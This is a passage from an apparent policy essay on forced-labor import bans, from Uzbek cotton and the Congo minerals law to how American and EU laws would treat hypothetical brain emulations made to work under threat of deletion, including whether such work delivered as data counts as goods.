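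The timing suggests that the boycott was not enough to end forced labor by itself. It had gone on for years when President Islam Karimov died in 2016, and the largest changes came under his successor, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. In 2017 Mirziyoyev's government ordered students and public employees home from the fields. It later raised pickers' pay and in 2020 abolished the state production quotas that had given local officials a reason to force people to work. But Mirziyoyev also wanted foreign investment and a textile industry that could sell to Western brands. The boycott stood in the way, which gave his government, already making reforms, another reason to complete them.

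Brands would have had little reason to trust the government's word about the change without monitoring by both the International Labour Organization (ILO) and Uzbek activists. The World Bank, which had lent money for Uzbek agriculture on terms that allowed it to suspend the loans over forced labor, supported the ILO's monitoring from 2015. The activists, some of whom the police had detained, checked the official account with their own interviews.

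Neighboring Turkmenistan supports this reading. Many brands also pledged to avoid its cotton, and in 2018 Customs blocked all of it. Turkmenistan had no comparable reform, allowed almost no independent monitoring and kept sending public employees to the harvest. Two countries are too few to prove this, and Turkmenistan depends less on cotton and earns most of its export income from gas. Still, stronger trade pressure achieved less there than a voluntary boycott did in Uzbekistan, where the government had decided to change. CSIS observes that ending state-imposed forced labor can take a decade or more and usually results from several forces together.

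### When workers lose their jobs

Critics object that bans hurt the people they are meant to help. If American customers stop buying, a factory may dismiss its workers, who took the job because their other choices were worse.

The classic example is Bangladesh. In 1992 Senator Tom Harkin proposed a ban on imports made by children under 15. Congress never passed it, but the threat frightened Bangladesh's garment makers, who sold much of their output to the United States. UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 1997* gives a rough estimate of 50,000 children dismissed, mostly girls. Follow-up visits found that some had gone on to crush stones, hustle in the streets or work in prostitution. The visits could not show how many children ended up in worse work and how many went home or to school, but they are good evidence that the dismissals seriously harmed some children.

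In 1995 the garment makers' association agreed with UNICEF and the International Labour Organization to stop dismissing children until there were school places for them. The children received a small monthly stipend, and employers were to offer their jobs to adult relatives. More than 8,000 children enrolled. The agreement dealt with much of the problem, but it came too late for most of the children who had already lost their jobs.

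Researchers have studied the Democratic Republic of the Congo more systematically. Section 1502 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires companies listed in the United States to report whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold might have financed armed groups in Congo or its neighbors. The law doesn't ban these minerals, but many buyers found it easier to avoid Congolese supplies. In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) used household surveys to compare infant deaths before and after the policy in villages near the affected mines and elsewhere. They estimated that the policy raised the probability of infant death near the mines by at least 143 percent, perhaps because mothers could afford less health care.

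Violence seems to have grown too. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found that armed groups looted civilians more often after the law. An armed group that taxes a mine has some reason to protect the miners, and it loses that reason when the mine stops earning. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More Legislation, More Violence?*, followed events until 2015 and estimated that battles rose by 44 percent and looting by 51 percent in territories with an average number of gold mines. This was probably because armed groups moved into gold, which is easier to smuggle.

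These results are disputed. Congo's government suspended small-scale mining in the eastern provinces for six months from September 2010, soon after the American law passed, and the studies cannot fully separate the effects of the suspension from those of the law. Supporters of the law point to later surveys in which about four in five miners of tin, tantalum and tungsten worked at sites free of armed groups. This is a gain for those miners, but it does not refute the finding that violence moved elsewhere. In 2024 the U.S. Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. The evidence that the policy harmed people near the mines is fairly strong, though the size of the harm is uncertain.

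Neither case directly tests a forced-labor ban, because most of the children and miners had chosen their work over worse alternatives, and losing it made them poorer. A worker kept in her job by threats may be glad to leave. The objection still applies to a migrant who went into debt to get her job, because dismissal would leave her with the debt and no wages. The Remedy Project found no substantial job losses in its nine cases, though the way it chose them would tend to exclude companies that closed. Uyghurs abroad, who can speak more freely than those in Xinjiang, strongly support the ban, according to CSIS.

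Supporters of bans reply that a government should lift a ban only after the employer has remedied the abuses. Murphy sees a ban as a last resort after strikes, advocacy and pressure from customers have failed, and argues that it gives the employer a strong incentive to restore workers' rights and return to the market. She also says that governments must seriously consider workers whom enforcement may harm. The reply is persuasive when the employer, like Top Glove, wants to return to the market and can afford the remedies. It would be stronger if the conditions for lifting a ban covered workers dismissed after it was imposed, since an employer could otherwise avoid paying workers by firing them. Such conditions do not help workers if the employer goes bankrupt or finds other customers.

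### When an emulation's work becomes unsaleable

If a ban leaves the hypothetical engineering firm without enough customers for the work of its 1,000 copies, the firm could treat them better and ask to return to the market, sell their work in countries without a ban, or stop running them. A dismissed garment worker can look for another job, even if it is a worse one, but a copy of the engineer cannot do anything unless someone pays for the computer she runs on.

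The firm might pause her. She would experience nothing, and if someone restarted her in ten years, she would resume mid-thought. She would have lost ten years with anyone she cared about, but she could still have a long life. Pausing is also cheap, since if a copy takes up 100 terabytes, the disks to hold her would cost about $2,000 at around $20 per terabyte. But if nobody ever restarts her, pausing her has the same result as deleting her.

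Whether deletion harms the engineer depends on what is bad about death. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because we no longer exist when it comes. In *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that death is bad because it deprives a person of the good life she would otherwise have had. On this view, deletion might deprive the engineer of little if she would otherwise have worked for years in constant fear, but it deprives her of a great deal if the firm could have let her rest and paid her. The firm should not be able to excuse the deletion by pointing to the miserable life it had planned for her.

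The other copies complicate this. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's memories, intentions and character, even if the survivor is not strictly the same person. On this view, a copy deleted an hour after her creation would lose little, because another copy would carry on nearly everything she cared about. Someone who thinks each copy is a separate person with her own life to lose would disagree. Even on Parfit's view, a copy would have more to lose the longer she had run.

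A ban would also lead the firm to make fewer copies in future. Jan Narveson (1973), in *Moral Problems of Population*, held that we should make people happy but have no duty to make more happy people. On that view, the ban harms nobody by preventing copies from being made. Philosophers who think every good life adds value to the world would count the ban as a loss if the copies' lives would have been worth living despite the mistreatment. Nearly all of these philosophers would welcome the ban if the lives would have been so bad that it was better not to live them. The case for a ban is therefore strongest against the worst treatment, and weaker against treatment that is unfair but leaves the copies glad to be alive.

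A legislature could avoid relying on any one of these views. It could require remediation for every copy that existed when it issued the ban. If the firm stopped running a copy, it would have to store her and later restart her in decent conditions. Without such a rule, the firm could delete all 1,000 engineers, make new ones from an old saved state and treat those well, and an inspector who checked only for current signs of forced labor would find none.

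## Would an emulation count as a forced worker?

An emulation would probably not count as a forced worker under present law. The hypothetical engineer, whose employer threatens to delete any copy that misses her quota, fits almost every part of the legal definition of forced labor, but a court would be unlikely to accept that she is a "person". A legislature could fix that with one sentence. Consent is a much harder problem, because the definition does not cover work that people do willingly, and an employer could copy the most willing worker it can find or edit a mind until it agrees.

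### The definition, and the word "person"

American and European laws share a definition of forced labor that goes back to the ILO's Forced Labour Convention of 1930. In the U.S. Code (2023), Section 307 defines it as "work or service" that someone obtains from "any person" through the "menace of any penalty" for refusing, when the worker has not volunteered to do it. The EU's product ban refers directly to the convention.

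"Work or service" is the easiest part of the definition to meet. The ILO's *Forced labour and related concepts* applies the phrase to every type of work, even activities that some countries do not regard as work, such as begging. Andrees (2008), in *Forced Labour and Human Trafficking*, a handbook for labor inspectors, adds that the nature and legality of the employment relationship are irrelevant. The firm therefore could not avoid the definition by arguing that the engineer has no contract, or that it owns her and so does not employ her.

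The ILO reads "any person" as all human beings, including children and undocumented migrants. Section 307 does not define "person". The default definition in federal law includes companies as well as individuals, and a 2002 statute adds every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* born alive. Neither provision deals with software. Recent court decisions are discouraging for the engineer. In 2022 the federal appeals court for patents held that an AI system could not be an inventor, because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The same year New York's highest court ruled, five to two, that an elephant named Happy was not a person who could challenge her confinement in a zoo.

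The engineer has a better argument than the AI system or the elephant. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive by being emulated, much as people survive a coma. If they are right, her lawyer could argue that she is a human being who now runs on a computer. This argument would work best for a single emulation of someone who has died. It is weaker for 1,000 copies, because they cannot all be the same person as one woman, especially if she is still alive.

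Several American states have tried to settle the matter in advance. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2, and by June bills were pending in five more states. None of these laws and bills has an expiry date, and none distinguishes present AI systems from later ones. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

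Maynard mentioned people who try to marry AI companions, so the sponsors probably did not have emulations in mind, but the bill's wording can still cover them. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) defines AI to include any program or machine that can imitate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning, and that produces its output by computation. An emulated engineer would easily fit that description. The bill would declare her nonsentient and bar her from owning property, according to the legislative research office's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states with laws against AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people. Their legislators seem to connect personhood more with human biology than with having a working mind.

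State laws do not control the meaning of a federal customs statute, so they would not by themselves let the firm's products in. But they suggest that Congress would have to act if it wanted Section 307 to protect emulations. Congress would not have to decide whether emulations may vote or marry, because it can define a word for a single statute. The next section of the code, which bans dog and cat fur, defines "person" for that section only. It also protects animals that the law does not treat as persons. In 2000 Congress amended Section 307 to specify that forced labor includes forced child labor. A similar sentence could add emulations of human brains.

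The European due diligence laws use human rights treaties to define the abuses that companies must look for. *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook by the ILO and the International Organisation of Employers, explains that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights in addition to their duty to obey national law. That would help the engineer, since a European customer could not excuse her treatment by pointing out that the permissive country allows it. But the treaties protect human beings, and the customer could reply that an emulation has no human rights to violate. The EU could answer by naming emulations in its own directive. Amending the treaties instead would require many governments to agree, perhaps including those of permissive countries.

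### Threats, and the freedom to leave

If a legislature has made the engineer a person for this purpose, the "menace of any penalty" is easy to show. The employer does not have to carry out the threat, and a threat against a co-worker also counts, so the firm could not safely threaten to delete a different copy instead. The ILO's examples of penalties include violence, but also exclusion from social life, loss of privileges and a move to worse conditions.

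The ILO also advises judging a threat from the point of view of the person threatened. This could matter for emulations, because people disagree widely about deletion. Someone who shares Parfit's view of survival might not mind losing the hour since she was copied, so a threat to delete her would do little to coerce her. A court would have to ask what this particular engineer believed and feared.

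The firm might make no threats and simply stop paying for the computer of any copy who stops working. Employers do not normally have to pay people who refuse to work, but the engineer cannot exist without the computer. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which a person is vulnerable to someone if she needs something to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski adds that the vulnerability shrinks as the number of independent suppliers grows. The firm's refusal to run the engineer for free would be ordinary hard bargaining if she could move to another company's computers and pay her own way, but very close to a death threat if she could run nowhere else.

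The last element is the lack of a voluntary offer. The ILO requires free and informed consent throughout the job, which the worker can withdraw at any time. A contract that the original engineer signed before her brain was scanned therefore cannot bind the copies, each of whom must be able to quit. None of them applied for the job, and each woke up already in it. The ILO lists being born into bonded status and being sold among the circumstances that can make work involuntary, and the copies' situation resembles both.

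The ILO and IOE stress that forced labor requires both involuntary work and coercion. Terrible conditions do not amount to forced labor if the worker accepted them freely and can leave.

### The indicators of forced labor

Inspectors rarely hear an employer make a threat, so they look for the ILO's 11 indicators of forced labor. One indicator may be enough in some cases, but usually it takes several. The table applies eight of them to emulations.

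| Indicator | Equivalent for an emulation | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No contact with anyone outside the firm | Yes |
| Debt bondage | Rent for computing time that her pay never covers | Yes |
| Intimidation and threats | Threats of deletion, resetting or extreme slowing | Yes |
| Retention of identity documents | The firm holds her only saved copy | Yes |
| Physical violence | Pain without injury | Yes, but it leaves no bruises |
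| Restriction of movement | No right to move to another computer | Partly |
| Withholding of wages | Pay that the firm records but never releases | Only if she can own money |
| Excessive overtime | Long hours at high speed, or daily resetting | Not as now written |

Changing the engineer's speed could isolate her even if she were not locked in. If she ran at 100 times human speed and a friend took an hour to answer a message, the wait would feel to her like more than four days. If the firm punished her by slowing her to a thousandth of human speed, almost three years would pass outside during what felt to her like one day.

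Debt bondage could be worse for emulations than for human workers. The ILO's 2012 booklet on the indicators describes employers who undervalue work and inflate charges for food and housing, and it notes that workers sometimes inherit debts. The firm would set both the engineer's pay and her rent. It could also charge every copy the full cost of the original brain scan. If the scan cost $10 million, 1,000 copies would owe $10 billion in total for one scan.

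Withheld wages are a useful sign of forced labor only where the employer owes wages. Under a law like the Ohio bill, the engineer could not own anything, so an inspector would find no unpaid wages. An employer who paid her nothing would then show fewer warning signs than one who paid wages late.

Restricted movement has the opposite defect, because nearly every emulation would show it, even those whose employers treat them well. Some confinement may also have a safety purpose. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation named Emma, whose makers confine her, watch her and modify her goals so that she will not endanger people. They argue that this could seriously wrong her even if the motive is good. The ILO accepts reasonable and proportionate restrictions on human workers, such as those at hazardous sites. An inspector might do better to ask whether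 an emulation can request a transfer and whether anybody would act on the request.

The indicators fail on overtime. At 100 times human speed, an eight-hour shift takes less than five minutes, so a limit in clock hours would be useless. Counting the hours the engineer experiences would solve that problem, but not the problem of resetting. Suppose the firm restores a copy every evening to her state that morning. She begins each day rested, remembers nothing of the day before and works eight hours. After a year the firm has had 365 days of work from her without a holiday, yet she remembers at most one day of it. A human worker in that position would be exhausted. The engineer is not, but she loses every day she has lived since the first reset, and none of the 11 indicators covers that loss.

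Resetting also affects consent. The firm could make the engineer an offer, note why she refused, reset her and try again with different wording. On the hundredth attempt she might accept, even though the firm had never lied to her, and she would not know that she had refused 99 times.

### When the worker agrees

Bostrom and Shulman propose that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. But they warn that consent is "not reliably sufficient" to protect such minds, even those as intelligent as adult humans. They particularly worry about engineered consent, and about an unusually compliant individual who copies itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" because the market rewards compliance.

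Copying can do this without anyone lying or making threats. A firm that needs 1,000 human engineers has to offer terms that the thousandth most willing candidate will accept, which usually benefits the other 999. A firm that can copy an engineer needs to satisfy only the most willing candidate. She might, for example, want no friends, no pay and no rest beyond what the work requires. Her consent could be sincere, and a million copies of her could still push every engineer with ordinary wishes out of the profession.

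In a 2016 dispute with Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulations, the economist Bryan Caplan predicted that a large majority of them would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argued that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not treat them as human either, and that their makers would choose docile brains to copy. In his view, the only selfish reason to treat workers better than slaves is that employers do not know how much each can do. Copying would remove that uncertainty, because an employer could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, measure what they achieved, and threaten all later copies with pain if they did less. Caplan (2016) added that docile slaves are more profitable because owners need not spend resources on "torture and scare" tactics. He does not find this prospect alarming, but only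 because he thinks emulations would feel nothing.

Hanson had already disputed an earlier version of this forecast in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that reviews research on historical slavery. Pain worked as an incentive in simple jobs that were easy to watch, such as picking cotton or rowing a galley. In jobs that needed judgment or creativity, owners often left slaves some control over their work and let them keep part of what they earned. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs, for which full control would be inefficient. He also expects the first people scanned to be successful volunteers in a society that forbids slavery. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered Caplan's later point about docile slaves. He doubts that today's most productive workers are docile, since they often have to take the initiative or persuade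 others.

Hanson's history is good evidence about people whom owners could not copy or reset, but weaker evidence about emulations, because an employer could run the same emulated engineer through the same morning under 50 different incentives and keep whichever worked best. The best incentive might well be kindness, but the employer would choose it for its effect on output and drop it for any job in which fear worked better. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, objected that fast emulations would be hard to supervise, since an owner who checked once a day might leave them alone for three or four years of their own time. Emulated overseers could presumably supervise them instead.

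Hanson and Caplan disagree less than they seem to. Hanson allows that full control would probably be efficient in some jobs, and that if the law permitted slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector. Caplan (2016) quotes Hanson as saying he carefully avoided claiming that emulations would not be slaves. Of Caplan's predictions, docility is the most awkward for a forced-labor law, because a workforce chosen for obedience would need few threats, and an inspector looking for coercion might find none.

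### Minds made to enjoy service

Some philosophers think a willing servant is not necessarily a victim. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), Steve Petersen argued that it could be permissible to build artificial people who want to do our chores. Nobody chooses the desires they start with. If genes and upbringing can give a woman a love of medicine without enslaving her, a designer could give a mind a love of laundry without enslaving it, and that mind might live a good life doing what it wants. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza replied in 2020 that a mind with human moral standing should have enough self-respect to value its own interests and enough freedom to reconsider the values its makers gave it.

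Bostrom and Shulman take a middle position. They do not think designing an AI with particular motivations is generally wrong, and they want any mind created to be likely to approve of its creation. But they advise against making minds that would probably live in misery, even if those minds would approve of their creation, because a designer could build in that approval.

Petersen's defense fits a mind designed from scratch better than it fits the engineer. She began with a human being's aims, which may have included raising a family and retiring. If the firm edits a running copy so that she no longer cares about them, it overrides the wishes of someone who already exists. The firm could reply that it edits the file before starting it, so the obedient engineer is a new person and nobody has lost anything. That reply has some force regarding the copy, but it does not address the woman who supplied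 the scan, who may never have agreed to let the firm make obedient versions of her.

### A coercion test or a welfare test

To protect emulations, lawmakers would have to choose what to forbid. A coercion test, like the one in Section 307, depends on whether the employer forced the worker. It respects workers' own decisions and needs no theory of what makes a life good, but it doesn't protect workers who are willing but miserable. A welfare test depends on how the worker's life goes, whatever she agreed to. Someone would have to write standards of treatment, such as minimum rest, a limit on distress and rules about deletion, for minds whose needs may differ from ours.

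Both tests would cover a firm that threatens to delete a copy if she misses her quota. The penalty depends on her work and she cannot leave, so she is a forced worker. Any reasonable standard of welfare would also rule out making her live in constant fear of death.

Suppose that a copy likes her work, knows that the firm will delete her at six o'clock and agrees to this every morning. Section 307 covers only work done under threat of a penalty for nonperformance, and the firm deletes her however well she performs, so the coercion test would probably allow this arrangement. The answer changes if the firm would delete her at noon for stopping work then, because she would be working to stay alive for the afternoon. If the firm hides the deletion from her, her consent is not informed, but a prosecutor would still have to find a threat.

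Under a welfare test, she passes if the standard counts only how she feels while running, since every day is a good one. If it also protects her future, she probably fails, unless the lawmakers accept Parfit's view that losing one day matters little when another copy carries on the rest. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by requiring the firm to store her each evening. At the earlier estimate of $2,000 a copy, storing 1,000 engineers every night would cost about $730 million a year. Recording only what had changed would be far cheaper, but the firm might still prefer to let the same engineers continue from one day to the next.

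The third case is a mind that the firm has edited to accept misery. She suffers through every hour, but sincerely says she wants to go on and would refuse an offer to leave. The coercion test doesn't cover her, because she is neither threatened nor unwilling, but her treatment clearly fails the welfare test. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by disregarding consent that an employer has edited into a worker. The ILO already treats forcing drugs on workers to control them as a form of violence, and editing a copy against her will is fairly comparable. If the firm edited the engineer before she first ran, a closer precedent is the law on children, whose consent the ILO considers irrelevant in the worst forms of child labor. But disregarding her consent establishes only that the work is involuntary. The coercion test still wouldn't cover her unless the law also treated the editing itself as coercion.

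Adding emulations to the coercion test would be the easier reform, because the wording exists and officials have experience with it. The welfare test would prevent more harm, but it would require proof of what an emulation feels, and it faces a political objection. Countries have minimum wages and limits on hours at home that workers cannot sign away, yet Section 307 lets in clothes sewn by exhausted and badly paid people as long as nobody forced them. The welfare test would therefore give an emulated engineer protection that a Bangladeshi seamstress lacks. Lawmakers could defend the difference by arguing that no factory owner can edit a seamstress to welcome exhaustion, or fill the factory with copies of one who does. That argument supports banning a short list of practices even when the worker consents, starting with editing workers to accept suffering, but it gives much less support to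 a full labor code for emulations alone.

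## Would existing laws cover work that arrives as data?

Even if the law counted the hypothetical engineer as a forced worker, the American and European product bans would miss much of what her employer sells. The bans apply to goods, and most of her work would reach customers as files or live help. The machines a factory builds from her drawings are goods, but it is unclear whether the bans cover goods that a forced worker only designed. The EU's due diligence directive covers services and design, but it binds only very large companies.

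### What counts as goods

Section 307 (*Convict-made goods; importation prohibited* in the U.S. Code) bars "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise" made abroad with forced labor. The live technical help can be forced labor, but it is almost certainly outside the ban because it isn't merchandise. If a copy of the engineer explains over a video link why a customer's pump keeps failing, nothing enters the country that Customs could refuse. If she also sends a corrected control program, it is less certain whether the ban covers that file.

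The most relevant court ruling on digital files is the Federal Circuit's *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015). ClearCorrect made plastic aligners that straighten teeth in small steps. Its American company scanned a model of a patient's teeth and sent the scan to an affiliate in Pakistan, which worked out the final position of each tooth and the steps in between. The affiliate sent back a file modeling the teeth for each aligner. The American company then 3D-printed these models and used them to mold the aligners.

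A competitor, Align Technology, complained to the International Trade Commission, which can use Section 337 of the Tariff Act to stop imports that infringe patents. In April 2014 the commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the digital models. The appeals court overturned the order two to one.

The majority held that "articles" in Section 337 means "material things", relying on dictionaries from the period and on how the act works. The act provides for seizing goods and alerting ports of entry, and its only remedy in 1930 was to keep goods out of the country, which is impossible with a satellite signal. Every item in the 95 pages of 1930 tariff lists was a physical thing. Judge O'Malley, who agreed with the result, added that Congress would have said so expressly if it had wanted a trade agency to regulate the internet.

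Judge Newman dissented, pointing out that another section of the Tariff Act defines an article to include "any commodity". She saw no sense in stopping software on a disc but not the same software sent electronically. She also argued that a court should not remove a remedy just because it is hard to enforce. Enforcement was not hard in this case, since the Pakistani company's American affiliate was within the commission's reach.

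The ruling would carry great weight in a case about Section 307. Both sections belong to the Tariff Act of 1930, courts presume that a word keeps its meaning throughout an act, and the same appeals court would hear the case. Section 307 also refers to ports, which suggests physical goods. The majority remarked that "goods" and "merchandise" mean tangible things too. That leaves only "wares" from Section 307's list, and anyone trying to block an import of data is unlikely to win on that word.

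But the court only had to decide what "articles" means in Section 337, so its remarks about the other words do not bind later judges. Section 307 both denies goods entry at the ports and prohibits their importation, and the prohibition could apply to something that never passes through a port. The Tariff Act's definition of "merchandise", which applies to Section 307 but not to Section 337, covers "goods, wares, and chattels of every description". That is broad, although a chattel is traditionally a physical possession.

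Customs has taken the broader view at least once. A Pittsburgh company asked whether it would owe duty on software it planned to buy online from developers in Eastern Europe and India. Customs ruled in *Internet; Importation; General Note 16(b)* (1998) that the software was both "merchandise" and "goods", and that sending it over the internet was an importation. This ruling is the best argument for applying Section 307 to the engineer's software. That argument weakened in 2024, when the Supreme Court decided that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A court would probably follow *ClearCorrect*, since the alternative would give Customs authority over a large part of the internet without a clear instruction from Congress.

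The Uyghur Act uses the same four words, as JD Supra notes, so it raises the same doubt. BGI Genomics, which the government added to the entity list in October 2026, sells gene sequencing as a service. If an American laboratory sends BGI a sample and receives the sequence as a file, the act's presumption may not apply to the file, although it would apply to a sequencing machine from the same group.

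### Imports that nobody declares

Even if a downloaded program is merchandise, Customs has no routine way to learn that it has arrived. The American tariff schedule lists "telecommunications transmissions" among things that "are not goods subject to the provisions of the tariff schedule". Customs therefore told the Pittsburgh company that it owed no duty and did not have to file the usual entry papers for the software. Officers use those papers to learn what a shipment contains and where it came from, and they rely on them to enforce a withhold release order.

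The exemption could mean that transmissions are not goods at all, or only that the tariff schedule does not apply to them. The second reading seems better. The U.S. International Trade Commission's 1997 schedule exempts corpses and their coffins in the same list, and coffins are plainly physical things that forced workers could make. In 2006 the Court of International Trade also described transmissions as goods that enter the country free of duty.

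An older ruling gives importers even more freedom. A man in South Dakota wanted to receive *The Mongol Messenger*, an English-language weekly, as a computer file from Ulaanbaatar and print it locally. In *The tariff classification of an electronically transmitted computer file, from Mongolia* (1993), Customs told him he could do so "without reference to any Customs regulation or requirement". The ruling is broad, but he had asked only about tariffs, so it does not settle what would happen if forced workers had written the paper.

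The firm's software would be easier to stop if it arrived on a physical drive, because *ClearCorrect* concerned only data that arrived electronically. But the customs paperwork would still reveal little, because under U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Valuation of CD-ROM subscription software*, the customs value of software on a disc is the value of the disc alone. A program worth $1 million on a $50 drive would count as a $50 import. The firm would also have no reason to use a drive. Sterne Kessler's *Federal Circuit panel decision 2-1 reverses U.S. International Trade Commission determination* (2015) warned that companies could escape the commission's authority by "splitting" data from the physical product and sending it electronically.

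### When the import is the engineer

A copy of the engineer would also arrive as a file, but even apart from that, the product bans fit her badly because the law can hardly count her as merchandise if it counts her as a person who can be a victim of forced labor.

If a court did treat her as merchandise, it would have to ask whether forced labor had produced her. If free technicians scanned the original brain, a fresh copy would be legal to import. A copy the firm saved after a year of work under threat is different, because forced labor gave her the experience the customer is paying for. But banning her import could seriously harm her, because Customs may destroy goods that an importer abandons.

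The law against slavery is a better fit. It is already a federal crime to knowingly bring into the United States a person held in involuntary servitude. That law punishes whoever brings the victim in, rather than treating the victim as contraband. If Congress extended the law to emulations, it would also have to decide who should pay for the computer a freed emulation runs on.

### A machine that a forced worker designed

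The engineer's copies calculated the loads, chose the materials and drew every part, and free workers built the machines in an ordinary factory. The machines are imported as physical goods, so *ClearCorrect* does not prevent Section 307 from applying. Section 307 bars them if forced labor "produced" them "wholly or in part".

On a broad reading of the ban, designing a machine is part of producing it. The statute's definition of forced labor includes all kinds of work, and the ban lists "produced" alongside "manufactured", so "produced" presumably covers something more. Customs has sometimes treated intellectual work as part of making a product. In 2013 the software company AvePoint asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection to determine its program's country of origin under government purchasing rules, and the agency counted the hours spent developing the program as part of manufacturing. That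 reasoning may not extend to a pump, which also has to be cast and assembled, because a program consists entirely of intellectual work.

On a narrow reading, "mined, produced, or manufactured" lists physical activities, and "produced" covers things such as cotton and milk that are neither mined nor manufactured. The rules for calculating customs duty give this reading some support, because they describe design work as "necessary for the production" of goods, as if it were separate from production. Under these rules, when a buyer supplies designs free to a foreign factory, Customs may have to add their cost to the value of the goods. How the buyer sends the designs seems to matter little. In *Internal Advice Request 14/93* (1995), a ruling on these rules, Customs observed that a buyer could have sent the same information by disk, on paper or by modem.

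The narrow reading also gives the ban a clearer limit. If design counts, a court will have to decide whether the ban also covers a machine because a forced worker wrote its manual or designed a tool used to build it.

Customs has given guidance on small contributions, but its example was a physical part. In 2021 it suggested that a product might escape the ban if forced labor's contribution was insignificant in both quantity and quality. According to Thompson Hine, Customs said a single part in a car's engine might be too minor to count unless it was essential to the engine or took a large share of the total labor. By that September, Mayer Brown (2021) reports, Customs had backed away from this position and left the question to the courts. Mayer Brown also notes that the statute has no exception for small amounts.

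According to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … the New CBP Supply Chain*, which comments on the June 2026 guidance for importers, "even a minor input, raw material, or upstream component" can make a whole shipment inadmissible. A complete set of drawings for a machine would hardly be a minor input, but it is unclear whether it would count as an input at all. The case for a ban would be stronger if the engineer also wrote the control software that the factory installed in the machine, because the software is a component that someone could identify and remove.

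The broad reading fits the purpose of the law better, since the firm profits from forced work whether the engineer draws the pump or assembles it. Customs would still find it hard to apply, because inspecting the pump would not show who designed it. The firm could also avoid the question by sending the drawings to a factory in the United States, as ClearCorrect's affiliate did with its models of teeth. Only the drawings would then cross the border, and they would be exempt from the tariff schedule even if the firm mailed them on paper. In *Systems Studies (engineering studies)* (1989), Customs applied an exemption for engineering data to Swedish studies of electricity networks, which consisted mostly of printed columns of numbers.

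### The European laws

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the EU's Forced Labour Regulation on June 26, 2026. The final version appeared unchanged in the EU's Official Journal in September, according to Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026).

According to Slaughter and May, the guidelines exclude services from the ban, even those that help bring a product to market, such as transport and warehousing. If free workers sew a shirt and a forced laborer drives it to the shop, the shop may still sell the shirt. Baker McKenzie explains that the Commission drew this line even though the international definition of forced labor includes services. Neither the European ban nor the American one therefore covers the engineer's live help.

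Her software has a somewhat better chance of coming under the European ban. The regulation defines a product as an item that people can value in money and trade, which does not obviously require a physical object. In 2021 the EU's highest court held, in a dispute over a sales agent's contract, that downloaded software with a permanent license could count as "goods". That ruling concerned a different law, so it is only a helpful comparison. Even under its reasoning, the firm could easily avoid the ban by renting the software to customers by the month, because that looks much more like a service.

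The machines raise the same question about design here as in the United States. The regulation covers forced labor at any stage of extraction, harvesting, production, manufacturing or processing, but does not mention design. If an authority decided that design was a stage of production, it would have trouble applying other parts of the regulation. When choosing its cases, it could not measure how much of a pump the drawings make up, and the company could not replace a design made with forced labor as it could replace a car's seat covers.

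The due diligence directive avoids most of these problems because it does not require a product. It covers suppliers that contribute to a company's goods or services, and it explicitly includes design and product development among their activities. A bank that buys live technical help from the firm and a carmaker that buys the firm's machines would both have to consider how the firm treats the engineer. A customer that ran copies of the engineer on its own computers would also have to consider how it treats them, because the directive covers a company's own operations. The existing French and German laws also apply to service companies, such as La Poste.

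The directive's weakness is that it covers few companies, only about 150 in Germany after the 2026 cuts. A software company with 300 employees is far below the threshold, so it could buy all its code from the firm and owe the engineer nothing under the directive. If it sold that code to a large carmaker, the carmaker would have to consider the risk further up its supply chain, but only after more serious or more likely risks. The EU law that does apply to companies of every size leaves out services.

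### Writing a law for digital work

The gap already affects human workers. In *Updating human rights law necessary to combat "digital forced labor"*, Thomson Reuters analyst Quinn (2024) worries about low-paid people who label data for AI systems, often in countries with weak labor laws. Quinn thinks courts might interpret current American laws to cover data but would prefer Congress to settle the matter. Quinn proposes forbidding anyone in the United States to use data derived from forced labor or labor abuses "for any purpose".

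A ban on use has an advantage over a ban on imports, because it applies no matter how or when the data arrived. But Quinn's version is too broad. It would stop a prosecutor from using the data as evidence against the employer, and "labor abuses" could include a late paycheck. "Derived" could also be read very broadly. If an AI model learned from a million labels and forced workers supplied a thousand of them, everything the model later wrote might be illegal to use.

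Quinn concedes that the rule would be hard to enforce and expects practical steps to follow once policymakers establish the need. Section 307's long disuse gives little reason for such confidence. Congress would do better to write the means of enforcement into the law.

A law covering digital work would first have to define it. "Data" would be too broad because it includes private emails, and "software" would be too narrow because it leaves out live help. The law could instead cover any work or service that someone performs abroad and a business pays for, whether it arrives as a file, over a live connection or as the design of a physical product. It would also have to limit how far it extends to things made with that work. If a customer uses an imported program to design a bridge, the law should probably apply to the program and not to the bridge. The 2011–2013 Congress considered part of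 this in a bill that would have given the International Trade Commission authority over digital imports, but the bill did not pass.

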